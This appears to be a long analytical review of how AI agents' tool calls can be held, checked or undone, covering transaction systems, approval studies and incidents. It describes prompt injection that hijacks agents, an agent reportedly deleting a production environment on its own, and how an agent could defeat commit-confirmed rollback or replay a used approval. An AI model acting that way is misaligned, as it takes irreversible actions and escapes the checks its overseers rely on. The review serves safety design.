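In SQLite, a small database program, the natural way to undo the creation of a table is to delete it. If the table numbered its rows automatically, deleting it left behind an empty internal table. This minor residue supports the choice of R2 over R1. But if a colleague had added a row in the meantime, deleting the table destroyed that row too. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared only the states before and after would have scored this as a perfect recovery.

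Narrower undo commands did better. For a changed row, the command restored the saved old value only if the row still held the agent's value. This kept a colleague's edits to other rows, and the command did nothing if the colleague had changed the same row. SQLite's built-in rollback command could not undo the agent's changes because the tool had made each one permanent before returning control to the agent.

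Even closing a browser tab has no single reversibility class, because the result depends on the browser and the page. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich editor was lost in all three. When the page saved every keystroke locally, the text returned in all three. The registry lists closing a tab as R3, which is too cautious for a page that autosaves and arguably too lenient for one that doesn't.

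These small tests used made-up files and were chosen to probe particular claims, so they don't measure the recovery rate on real systems. The colleague also always waited for the agent to finish, but on a busy system someone could save a change between the check and the restoration.

### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

The labels are meant to determine when an agent has to stop and ask. To see how often this would happen, Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 runs that other researchers had recorded. Some came from AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions planted in emails or web pages can hijack an agent, and the rest from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Planted instructions appeared in 949 of the runs, and the other 1,209 involved no attack.

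An attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of them its success could be linked to a particular action. The paper's rules would have paused that action in all 29 runs. A simple read/write rule, which requires approval before any call that changes something, would have paused it in 18.

All 11 extra cases come from simulated Slack workspaces and depend on one added rule. Once an agent has read any data, a call that could send data to an unapproved destination counts as R4. This includes fetching a web page, since the requested address can carry stolen information. When the authors treated web visits as ordinary reads, their rules also paused only 18. The improvement therefore comes from watching outgoing data, not from grading reversibility. A read/write rule with the same addition might have done just as well, but the authors did not test one.

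The finer grades did not reduce the number of approval requests either. Over the 1,209 harmless runs, the graded rules would have produced 1,904 requests and the read/write rule 1,895. The totals are close because 1,819 of the requests under each come from customer service. In the other 97 harmless runs, the graded rules would have produced 85 requests and the read/write rule 76, a 12% increase over the read/write rule. The graded rules would have produced fewer requests in office tasks (24 against 28) and more in Slack (47 against 34).

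Saving a copy before each change removed one request from the harmless runs in the replay, although in principle it should cut requests because it can make a risky edit reversible. Only 15 of 59 additions to files qualified, and 14 of those were in runs with planted instructions. A saved file also does not help with a customer's booking or order.

All the recordings are of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Newer models may act differently, and some resist planted instructions much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests from July in which attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against its latest models without extra safeguards, but 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The replay also cannot measure harm prevented, because nobody approved or refused the agent's requests. The count continued after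 each request as if the agent had gone ahead.

### What reviewers do with the requests

Pausing a harmful action helps only if the reviewer refuses it. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of requests. Most requests are probably for safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

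Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with that check, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. Yan found more resistance among 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant. Those who had to decide on every action still approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, or 32% excluding a phone call to the airport that nearly everyone allowed. Twelve of 34 participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that the task didn't require it to touch.

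The paper's rules would have paused 29 attacks. About four of these would be refused at the rate Anthropic found, and about 17 at the rate Yan found. Neither experiment used these attacks, so the figures are only a rough guide, but many of the attacks would go through at either rate.

Asking users for approval more often could make this worse. Yao and colleagues estimate that if programs asked about every tool not labelled safe, requests in applications would rise from 32.5% to 82.6% of the cases where the tool is not destructive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damaged files. In 80 of them, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31, the request had shown a command without making its effect on the files clear.

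*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who described clicking through familiar requests, suggests showing in each request whether the user could recover from the action. This could direct attention to the few calls that need it. It could also backfire, because people will approve an action more readily if it is labeled restorable, and Sufi disagreed with 30 of the 31 such labels. A safer request would identify the saved copy and who can restore it, and would omit the word "restorable" if no copy exists.

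## Software that delays or undoes an agent's tool calls

A person reviewing an approval request has to judge an action before anyone has seen its result. Several research systems instead use an idea from databases: they group an agent's tool calls and decide at the end of the group whether to keep the results.

A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If every step succeeds, the database commits the transaction, making the changes permanent. If any step fails, the database aborts the transaction and restores the old values. Banks use transactions to move money between accounts, so that $100 isn't taken from one account without being added to the other. Separate systems can share a transaction through two-phase commit. Each system first prepares its part and guarantees that it can finish, and a coordinator then sends all of them a command to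 commit or abort. Every system must support the prepare step, and other work may have to wait until the coordinator's command arrives.

A saga avoids that wait because each step takes effect immediately. But if an agent books a flight and a hotel and later compensates by cancelling them, both bookings are real in the meantime, and the airline, the hotel and other customers can act on them.

### GoEx: act first, check afterwards

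Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for applying these ideas to language models in *GoEx*. People struggle to check a model's code before it runs, and they argued that judging the outcome is often easier. They acknowledged that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report. To reduce the risk of acting before checking, their software offers an undo. Where no undo exists, it limits the possible damage, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it.

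GoEx can undo changes to databases and files in two ways. With versioning, the database keeps a transaction open until the user accepts the result, or Git saves the earlier files. This guarantees that the change can be undone, but an open transaction can keep other users waiting. With reversal, the model writes a second command to undo the first, and GoEx tests both in an isolated container. For a database, the container holds a minimal imitation that the model also writes, so the same misunderstanding could affect both commands and the test.

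For web services, GoEx keeps a table of inverse calls and records whether each one worked. For a new kind of call, the model guesses the inverse, and the design allows for that guess to be wrong once. That is reasonable for a calendar entry, but a mistake with a payment could be expensive. GoEx can save a copy of an email before deleting it, but it cannot recall one the agent has sent. It also limits damage in a crude way, by searching the user's request for the name of a service and supplying only that service's credentials. An agent asked to send a Slack message therefore cannot reach the user's bank, but it can still send the wrong message. The paper describes a design and does not measure how often recovery works.

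### Atomix: separating execution from settlement

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets an agent keep working while software decides when its actions become final. In the paper's main example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. The flight hold is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can unsend the email.

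Each tool needs an adapter, a small piece of code that records what a call affects and how to reverse it. The orchestrator, the program that runs the agent, decides which calls belong together. The booking then goes through these steps:

1. The agent calls the three reservation tools. Because the reservations can be cancelled, Atomix lets them through immediately and returns the real confirmations.
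2. The agent calls the email tool. The adapter keeps the email and tells the agent that it is in a queue.
3. Once every call has returned or stopped, the orchestrator seals the transaction. If the agent tries to add another action after this, the whole transaction aborts.
4. Atomix checks that no earlier work on the same reservations is still unfinished.
5. If the transaction commits, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If it aborts, Atomix discards the email and cancels the reservations, starting with those that depend on others.

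The fourth step matters when several agents share a resource. Atomix gives each transaction *T* a number, *e*(*T*), that marks its place in the order. It also keeps a marker for each resource *r*, called a frontier, which shows how far earlier work on that resource has finished. The transaction can commit only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* read or changed.

If one agent's transaction has already begun changing the hotel booking, a second agent's transaction has to wait. If the second transaction has read something that the first one's change makes out of date, it aborts and tries again with current information.

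An abort does not always leave the user where they started. If the flight booking fails, Atomix can cancel the hotel reservation, but the user still owes the fee. Atomix marks that outcome as unresolved and reports it to the operator. The hotel may also have turned another guest away while it held the reservation.

The hold on the email lasts only until the transaction settles, which may take seconds, so it gives a person little time to notice a mistake. Atomix also doesn't check whether the user would have wanted the action. Lobstar Wilde's transfer succeeded technically, so Atomix would have held it briefly and then released it. A developer can add a test just before the commit, but Mohammadi and colleagues leave it to others to decide what to test for.

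### What the Atomix experiments found

The first experiment used simulated customer service tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call a 30% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a change that took effect without the agent getting a reply. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or unwanted changes. Most of the alternatives completed between 0% and 7%. But replaying from a saved checkpoint completed 16 of 30, so Atomix had no clear advantage over a much simpler method on this test.

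A second experiment separated the two. In each run, the agent prepared an email, and then one of five events, such as a tool failure or a timeout, should have stopped the email from going out. The experiment included 100 runs for each event.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel (reserve first, then confirm or cancel) | 0 |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 0 |
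| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly labelled | 300 |
| Saga | 400 |
| No transaction system | 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The saga did badly because it sends first and compensates later, and no compensating action can unsend an email. The saga failed on four of the five causes and checkpoint replay failed on two, so the 500 trials are closer to five tests repeated many times than to 500 independent tests.

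Two older methods matched Atomix's perfect score, but only with special code for the email tool. Try-Confirm-Cancel needed about 50 lines and the method with locks needed about 30, while an Atomix adapter took 17. The methods also performed similarly in a simulation that combined faults, competing agents and confirmations. With faults in 10% of cases, 84% of Atomix's results were clean, compared with 79% to 82% for three alternatives, a difference too small to show which was better. One of those alternatives made agents wait about 96 milliseconds on average, and another avoided waiting by rejecting outdated work. Atomix's main advantage here is convenience, since simpler methods can be equally safe if someone sets them up properly for every tool.

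The row for a wrongly labelled email shows how much depends on the adapters. In another test, wrong labels let 17 of 200 irreversible actions escape, and adapters that described the affected resources too narrowly allowed 66 conflicts in 200 runs. The disagreements over the draft R0–R4 labels suggest that such errors are likely in practice.

### Cordon: checking the whole task

Some harmful tasks consist entirely of steps that look normal. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message that could expose the key.

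Cordon records which results the agent used to produce later ones, so it can connect the message to the logs even if the agent has reworded their content. It writes file changes to a separate copy of the workspace, which the agent can read as though the changes had already been applied, and holds messages and other external actions in an outbox. When the task is ready to commit, Cordon checks the whole chain against the user's request, the agent's permissions and a set of rules. It then either applies the file changes and releases the messages, discards everything, or refers a particular action to a person.

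Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, including hidden changes to security settings and mass deletions. An agent without Cordon completed the harmful action in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the harm was done. Cordon intercepted all 45 in time. This perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for and adapted the competing checks themselves.

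Intercepting an action also doesn't guarantee that it is stopped, because a reviewer may approve it. In one set of runs, every approval request was granted, and the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. Automatic refusal reduced the average to 23.6 seconds because risky tasks ended early. Real reviewers would fall somewhere between always approving and always refusing, and Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code suggests that many would approve.

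In 15 trials with scripted mistakes, Cordon's rollback removed every unwanted change to local files in a median of about four milliseconds, and the task could continue each time. Two common Git commands left a median of 73 differences because they ignored new files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding a cleanup command fixed most of this but did not restore changed file permissions, and three of the 15 trials still failed. Cordon did not noticeably harm ordinary work. The score on τ-bench was 90% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and the score on a set of command-line tasks was 100% in both cases.

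Discarding failed work can improve an agent's results. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) tested a data analysis agent that saves a step only after checking it. The agent scored 90% on one group of tasks, but 78.3% when failed steps stayed in its workspace and memory. These tasks involved no payments or messages, so discarded steps had no effect outside the agent's workspace.

### Who chooses the compensating action

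*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add compensation to existing agents without delaying their tool calls. RAC logs every call. When one fails, RAC retries it if the problem looks temporary, and then asks a language model to find another tool for the job. If that fails too, RAC works backward through the log, compensating the most recent action first, since later actions may depend on earlier ones. It then updates the agent's context with an account of what happened. For example, an agent about to charge a fee for changing a reservation can see that RAC has reversed the change, and leave out the fee.

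The RAC paper criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to plan the task, choose each compensating action and fill in its details. The model could pick the wrong cancellation tool or supply the wrong booking number. RAC lets developers specify in advance which tool undoes another, such as the tool that cancels a flight booking. If developers haven't specified one, RAC also relies on a language model.

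In most of the paper's tests, a model chose the pairs. Two of the tasks with unexpected failures were repeated with hand-written pairs, and RAC succeeded in all three runs of each task either way. The worry about models is sensible, but these results neither confirm it nor show that hand-written pairs are safer.

In the hardest task, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one, while agents without either system failed every time. With the more capable GPT-5.4, every system, including RAC, failed all three runs. The paper attributes the worse results to hallucination, though three runs are too few to tell.

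RAC was usually much cheaper than SagaLLM on difficult tasks, partly because SagaLLM makes a new plan whenever something unexpected happens. In one test with a permanently broken machine and without the usual limits, SagaLLM used five million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. SagaLLM's published code needed repairs before it would run, so the original might have behaved differently. Even so, any system that reverses actions automatically should limit how many it reverses.

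A more serious weakness of RAC is that it assumes a tool had no side effects if it can't find a compensating action. The rule exists because printing can't be undone, so a stricter rule would raise an error whenever an agent printed a line of text. But most emails can't be unsent either, and RAC would skip them during a rollback. Waghmare and Sufi's scale treats unknown tools as irreversible, which causes more interruptions but is safer.

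### Restoring a checkpoint can repeat a payment

Many agent programs save checkpoints, copies of the agent's conversation and progress, so that the agent can continue after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier point but does not undo its actions in outside services, such as bank transfers. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob and then crashes. The program restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it pays again and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

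Payment services normally prevent duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique reference attached to each request. If a second request has the same key, the server returns the first result and does not pay again. This works for ordinary programs because they can repeat a request exactly. A language model writes the request again from scratch and may generate a new key, in which case the bank treats the retry as a second payment. Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't reliably help, since small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

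In a test with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten runs that were restored and in none of the ten that weren't. Bob could also cause the crash deliberately if the agent used a service he controlled, such as one that confirms receipts. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated calls or related problems in 12 agent frameworks, none of which guaranteed that a tool call would happen exactly once.

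Restoring a checkpoint can also make a used approval usable again. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment of approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. In the experiment, this worked both times when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the service kept a list of used approvals.

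One remedy is to prevent the model from setting the key. In Atomix, the tool or its adapter supplies the key, so the model cannot change it by rewriting its request. Mohammadi and colleagues have checked that this protection survives a crash, but only with small software tests.

ACRFence would instead keep an effect log, a record of irreversible calls that survives when the agent's memory is rolled back. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. If only the reference number differed, ACRFence would return the old result without paying again. If the recipient had changed, it would block the payment until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. The paper proposes ACRFence without building it, and acknowledges that the comparing model could make mistakes or be fooled. Some cases would be hard for anyone to judge, since a second $500 payment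 to Bob could be an accidental repeat or a new payment that the user wants. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) has since set out machine-checked rules for resuming an agent, tested five frameworks against them and provided a fix for the software that saves checkpoints.

Duplicates can also happen without a restore. After a timeout, the agent may not know whether a payment failed, succeeded or is still in progress. Checking the account is not always enough, because a payment still in progress may not appear yet. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, point out that idempotency keys can expire, so a retry that was safe earlier may create a second payment later. Trofimov and Novikov note that a refund is risky too, because it gives away money if the first payment never went through.

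Zhu and colleagues compared ways to recover from such uncertainty in 37 simulated cases. Their planner could confirm that the task had finished safely in 28 of them, and so could three simpler methods. The tie suggests that better planning can't make up for evidence a service doesn't provide. The planner had a list of everything that might have happened, which an agent dealing with a real bank would not have.

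### When outside services do not cooperate

The main objection to all these systems is that they depend on services their designers don't control. Email servers and most web services have no prepare step, and many actions can't be fully undone. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol and found that its standard labels could not fully express any of the guarantees a transaction system needs. An agent that loses contact with a shop may never find out what happened, because there may be no recovery procedure like the one databases use when they lose contact with each other.

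Mohammadi and colleagues accept part of this objection. If a task ends with a bank transfer and an email, Atomix must release one before the other, and the second may keep failing after the first has gone through. Atomix can limit retries, stop and record which actions went through, but it can't guarantee that both succeed or both fail. They argue that no software placed on top of ordinary services can.

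They reply that a hold requires much less cooperation than an undo. An adapter can hold an email on the user's side without the email provider's help. This works well for messages that can wait until the end of a task, but less well when the agent needs a response before it can continue. An agent negotiating a price, for example, has to send an offer to learn whether the seller will accept it.

Other researchers want to change the services themselves. Patil and colleagues suggested in 2024 that services should let agents preview an action and attach a transaction number to it. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) goes further, proposing that a service should pass this number to every other service it calls and be able to revert all the resulting changes. It also calls for private copies of a service's data that use few resources, for agents to experiment on. These measures would solve much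 of the problem, but the companies that would have to pay for them may gain little. Chan and colleagues expect merchants to resist reversals, and merchants would have the same reasons to resist these measures.

### Parallax and the case for prevention

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design that prioritizes prevention. The process that runs the language model cannot carry out any action. It sends proposals to a separate process, which checks them against fixed rules and then, if necessary, with automatic classifiers, a second language model and a person. If the person doesn't answer within five minutes, the system refuses the action by default. A timed hold, by contrast, usually releases the action if nobody objects.

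Parallax also includes rollback. Before it deletes or overwrites a file, it saves a copy, and by default it keeps up to 100 copies for 30 days. But Fokou promises reversibility only for what the system itself controls. Sent emails, published messages and calls to other companies' services may be permanent, so the system has to rely more on checks made before it acts. Fokou recommends that a human approve irreversible actions like these.

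Fokou tested the checks by sending harmful tool calls straight to them, as if an attacker had already taken over the model. Across 280 test cases, the default settings blocked 98.9% of attacks with no false alarms, and the strictest settings blocked all of them. The evaluation measured blocking, false alarms and speed but not recovery, so it doesn't show how much rollback adds. Few of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command, which weakens the advice to rely on human approval.

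Fokou's argument is strong for emails and payments, but it is a stronger objection to sagas and RAC than to Atomix or Cordon, which also stop some external actions before they happen. Parallax checks whether an action looks harmful, so it would probably allow a booking confirmation email just before the flight reservation failed. Atomix would hold that email until the reservation was settled, but it would send a harmful email if the rest of the task had gone smoothly.

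## Commands to networks, cloud systems and physical equipment

A company whose agent repairs its own servers does not need an outside party, such as an airline or a bank, to agree before it undoes a repair. But the system is already faulty when the agent begins, and a bad repair can make an outage worse while customers wait.

### How STRATUS repairs a cloud service

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes four agents that repair cloud services without human help. The services run on Kubernetes, which starts and replaces pods, the small units of software that make up a service. One agent detects faults and another diagnoses them, but neither is allowed to change anything. A third carries out repairs, and a fourth undoes repairs that fail.

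The system scores how bad a state *s* is with a weighted sum:

µ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

*A* is the set of active alerts, *V* the set of broken service commitments and *L* the set of unhealthy machines. A total outage scores infinity. Before a repair, the agent records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the score is the same or lower, the repair stays. If it is higher, the undo agent restores the recorded state, and the repair agent can try another plan. The paper calls this rule transactional no-regression, and illustrates it with invented scores:

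| Repair | Before | During | After the last command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12 | 18 | 9 | Keep |
| Upgrade a service | 15 | 22 | 11 | Keep |
| Upgrade with a faulty version | 15 | 24 | 30 | Undo, back to 15 |

The rule has to tolerate a temporary rise in severity, because many good repairs involve stopping something first. The paper proves that the severity between repairs never exceeds its starting value, because every repair either ends no worse than it began or is undone. But the proof covers only the states that the other agents see between repairs. Customers are also affected during each repair, so in the last example they would experience a severity of 30 before the undo.

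The proof also requires that only one agent change the system at a time, that each repair have a limited length, and that the undo restore the earlier state exactly. The lock that enforces the first condition applies to STRATUS's own agents, so a human engineer working on the same outage could make a change that the undo then overwrites, as happened to the colleague's edits in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests.

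STRATUS saves the state of each component before a command changes it. To undo a repair, the undo agent restores the saved states in reverse order, just as RAC works backward through its log. Kubernetes makes this fairly easy. An operator describes the desired state, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the system until it matches, so the undo agent only has to resubmit the old description.

Restoring the old description does not undo everything. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that data inside applications and interactions with outside systems may need more elaborate compensation. For example, if a faulty version of a shop's software rejects orders for five minutes, restoring the previous version does not bring back the customers who were turned away.

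### Which commands STRATUS refuses

A command that can't be undone would break the guarantee, so STRATUS either refuses it or changes it into one that can. For example, it moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them. It blocks the deletion of a namespace, a named area of Kubernetes that can hold an entire application. Railway's delayed deletion similarly protects stored data, but only for 48 hours.

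STRATUS also blocks commands that open an interactive editor or terminal, since the agent cannot use one and would wait until the session timed out. About 10.5% of the commands from the GPT-4o version would have hung without this block. STRATUS also forbids chained commands, loops and commands built from the output of other commands, because there are too many combinations to check. Where Kubernetes supports it, the agent previews a command before applying it.

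The paper acknowledges that its rules may miss some destructive commands. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a stricter design that limits a repair agent to seven predefined types of action. A separate program checks each proposed repair before it runs and explains any rejection, and the agent gets up to three attempts. This restriction rules out actions the designers did not foresee, including useful repairs as well as destructive commands.

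The 20-command limit offers only partial protection, since one command was enough to delete PocketOS's database. Chen, Pan and colleagues chose the limit after finding that agents solved few additional problems beyond about 15 steps, and they did not measure how much damage 20 commands could do.

### Results with and without undo

The researchers tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which introduce faults into small cloud applications built for testing. The main version used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. To find out what the undo contributed, they also ran one version that tried new repairs without undoing failed ones and another that had only one attempt.

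| Version | AIOpsLab, 13 repair problems | ITBench, 18 repair problems |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 solved (69.2%) | 9 solved (50%) |
| Retry without undo | 3 solved (23.1%) | 9 solved (50%) |
| One attempt | 2 solved (15.4%) | 2 solved (11.1%) |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped little unless the agent first undid the failed repair, probably because each failure leaves another fault behind and the next attempt starts from a worse position. The best competing agent solved 46.2% of the tasks.

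On ITBench, undo made no difference to the score. In eight of the 18 problems, the fault disappeared when the affected pod restarted, because the program that had introduced it did not recognise the new pod. STRATUS solved these problems by restarting pods one at a time. According to the paper, a real configuration error or broken disk would usually survive a restart. On the next attempt, the agent also corrected many of its mistakes, such as switching a service to a software version that did not exist.

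The AIOpsLab result is the better evidence for undo, but the gain is only six more problems solved out of 13. The result may also overstate the benefit, because the 69.2% comes from the best of several settings for the model's randomness, all tested on the same 13 problems. The other settings scored between 33.3% and 56.4% with undo. All of these beat the 23.1% without undo, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the headline figures imply. A newer model might get more repairs right the first time and need undo less often.

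Neither benchmark tested the safety rule directly. The researchers recorded success, time, steps and cost, but they did not measure how much worse failed repairs left each system, which is the most important measurement for a rule meant to prevent lasting harm.

Undo and retry were also slow. STRATUS spent an average of 13.5 minutes on an AIOpsLab problem, compared with just over one minute for the version with a single attempt. The four problems it failed to solve took 22 to 35 minutes each. During a real outage, a company might prefer to call an engineer after the second failed attempt.

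An agent's decision to keep a repair is only as reliable as the checks behind it. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program. Every pod looked healthy, so an agent that checked only the pods would have declared the service repaired, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS kept working on the repair because it also sends test requests and checks whether the original alert has cleared. After it corrected the program, all 120 requests succeeded.

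*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, counts STRATUS's rule as a form of rollback. It finds that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### The AWS interruption and Kiro

One reported failure on a production system involved the kind of command that STRATUS is meant to block. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times, as relayed by Reuters, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The newspaper's sources said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

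Amazon disputes the cause and attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and says it received no customer inquiries about it. The Decoder reports that the region was in mainland China and that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence".

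A senior Amazon employee quoted in The Stack said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS, while The Decoder quotes the company as saying the second incident did not involve a "customer facing AWS service".

The two explanations of the December interruption are compatible. Excessive permissions would explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Amazon's statement does not address that choice or the interruption's reported length of 13 hours. Its comparison with other developer tools is fair on permissions, since a person with the same role could have given the same command. But an ordinary tool deletes an environment when someone tells it to, whereas the newspaper's sources say the agent chose this repair itself.

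Deleting and recreating an environment can be a reasonable repair, because engineers often keep a complete description they can rebuild it from. If the 13-hour figure is right, the rebuild was far too slow to serve as an undo. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems. That could prevent a repeat if the reviewer checks what the agent may do with the access as well as who is asking for it.

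### Changes that cut off their own operator

STRATUS's undo agent has to reach the system it is restoring. If a repair breaks the connection between them, the agent may know which setting to change back but be unable to do so. Network engineers have long faced this problem because they configure routers over the same networks those routers support. Mike (2022) recalled on a network operators' mailing list that, after some typing errors, someone had to travel to a site hours away to regain control.

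The usual protection is a command called "commit confirmed". Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* explains how it works on the company's routers and switches. NETCONF is a standard protocol that programs use to configure network devices, so an AI agent could use the command as easily as a person.

1. The operator prepares a new configuration and sends it with a request for confirmation.
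2. The device checks the configuration for errors, puts it into effect and starts a timer, set to ten minutes by default.
3. The operator tests the change, including whether the device is still reachable.
4. If everything works, the operator sends a second commit. The device cancels the timer and makes the change permanent.
5. If no second commit arrives in time, the device reloads its previous configuration.

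Suppose an agent changes a firewall rule and accidentally blocks its own address. It can no longer send a correction or the confirmation needed to keep the change. Without that confirmation, the device restores the old configuration when the timer runs out. This requires no connection because the old configuration and the timer are both on the device. The lockout therefore lasts ten minutes instead of however long it takes someone to drive to the site.

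Commit confirmed undoes a change unless the operator confirms it, so a mistake can be reversed without anyone noticing it. Under Railway's delayed deletion, someone has to act to stop a mistake from becoming permanent. Commit confirmed also undoes a correct change if the operator forgets to confirm it. Juniper devices announce the rollback to everyone logged in, and the operator can then apply the change again.

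The NETCONF standard adds a second trigger for rollback. As quoted in *RFC 6241 Ambiguity* (2019), it requires the device to restore the old configuration if the operator's session ends for any reason before the timer runs out. If operators expect to lose the session, perhaps because the change gives the device a new address, they can turn this off with the "persist" setting.

An agent can easily defeat the protection. If it automatically sends the second commit without testing the change, the timer only reverses changes that cut the agent off. A change that leaves the agent connected but disconnects a thousand customers would become permanent. An agent could also keep renewing the timer, or set it to the maximum of 4,294,967,295 seconds, about 136 years. It would be safer if a separate program tested the network from the customers' side before sending the second commit, and if the agent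 had no control over the timer.

The rollback restores the device's settings but not the calls and transactions that failed in the meantime. A short timer limits that loss. If the tests take three minutes, a five-minute timer leaves some margin and halves the longest possible outage.

### The CrowdStrike update

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software caused failures that had to be corrected from outside the affected computers. No AI agent was involved, but an agent that manages a company's computers could send out a similar update.

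CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released an update to its Falcon sensor, a program that monitors Windows machines for signs of attack, at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. The sensor expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21, so the sensor tried to read memory outside the permitted area and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it, and machines that connected later were safe.

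By then many machines had received the update. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The corrected file was available, but a machine that crashed soon after starting could not stay online long enough to download it.

CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) told customers to restart each machine first, preferably on a wired network so that the machine would connect sooner and might download the corrected file before crashing. If that failed, someone had to start the machine in a recovery mode, find the faulty file and delete it. Machines with encrypted disks could require a recovery key. For virtual servers, administrators could attach the disk to a working server and delete the file there, or restore a copy of the disk from before 04:09, which would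 lose anything saved since.

The repair meant deleting one file, but most of the work was in reaching the machines. Microsoft released a tool that started them from a USB stick, and Microsoft's *KB5042429* (2024) also describes starting them over a local network when security rules or missing ports ruled out USB. Both methods bypassed the broken copy of Windows.

According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), recovery was manual at first, and automated techniques followed on 22 July. Compared with the week before the update, more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The 97% and 99% figures include machines that never crashed, so they overstate the recovery rate among those that did. If a quarter of all machines had crashed, for example, 97% overall would mean that 88%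 of the crashed ones were back online.

A local fallback like commit confirmed could have shortened the outage. The sensor could keep the previous file and load it again if the machine crashed before confirming that the new one worked. The fallback would have to run before the faulty file loaded, or it would crash as well. CrowdStrike instead promised better checks, rollback testing and staggered releases that begin with a small group of machines. Staggering would reduce the number of machines that crash before someone notices, but it would not repair them.

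Microsoft has since built another way to repair machines that cannot start. *Resilience in action for Windows devices* (Sandhu, 2025) describes quick machine recovery, in which a separate recovery system connects to the internet, looks for a fix that Microsoft has published and installs it. At its release in July 2025, the feature was on by default in the Home edition of Windows but off in the Pro, Education and Enterprise editions. Companies that leave it off will still have to repair their machines in person. One reader pointed out that the recovery system would usually have no internet access on networks that admit only authenticated devices without extra preparation.

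### Switches and the equipment behind them

Power companies use a hold for commands to physical equipment. Under the international standard IEC 61850, a program must follow a defined procedure to move a switch on a protection device and cannot just write the desired position, as WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 Control Model* explains. One such procedure is select-before-operate.

The controller first sends a "select" command for a particular switch. While the switch remains selected, no other device can operate it. The controller then sends an "operate" command to move it. Schneider Electric's *Control Models* describes an option called enhanced security, in which the device reports whether the operation succeeded. *Supervisory Control* adds that commands must pass authorisation checks and interlocks, which block an operation under unsafe conditions, and that a status signal then updates the operator's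 screen.

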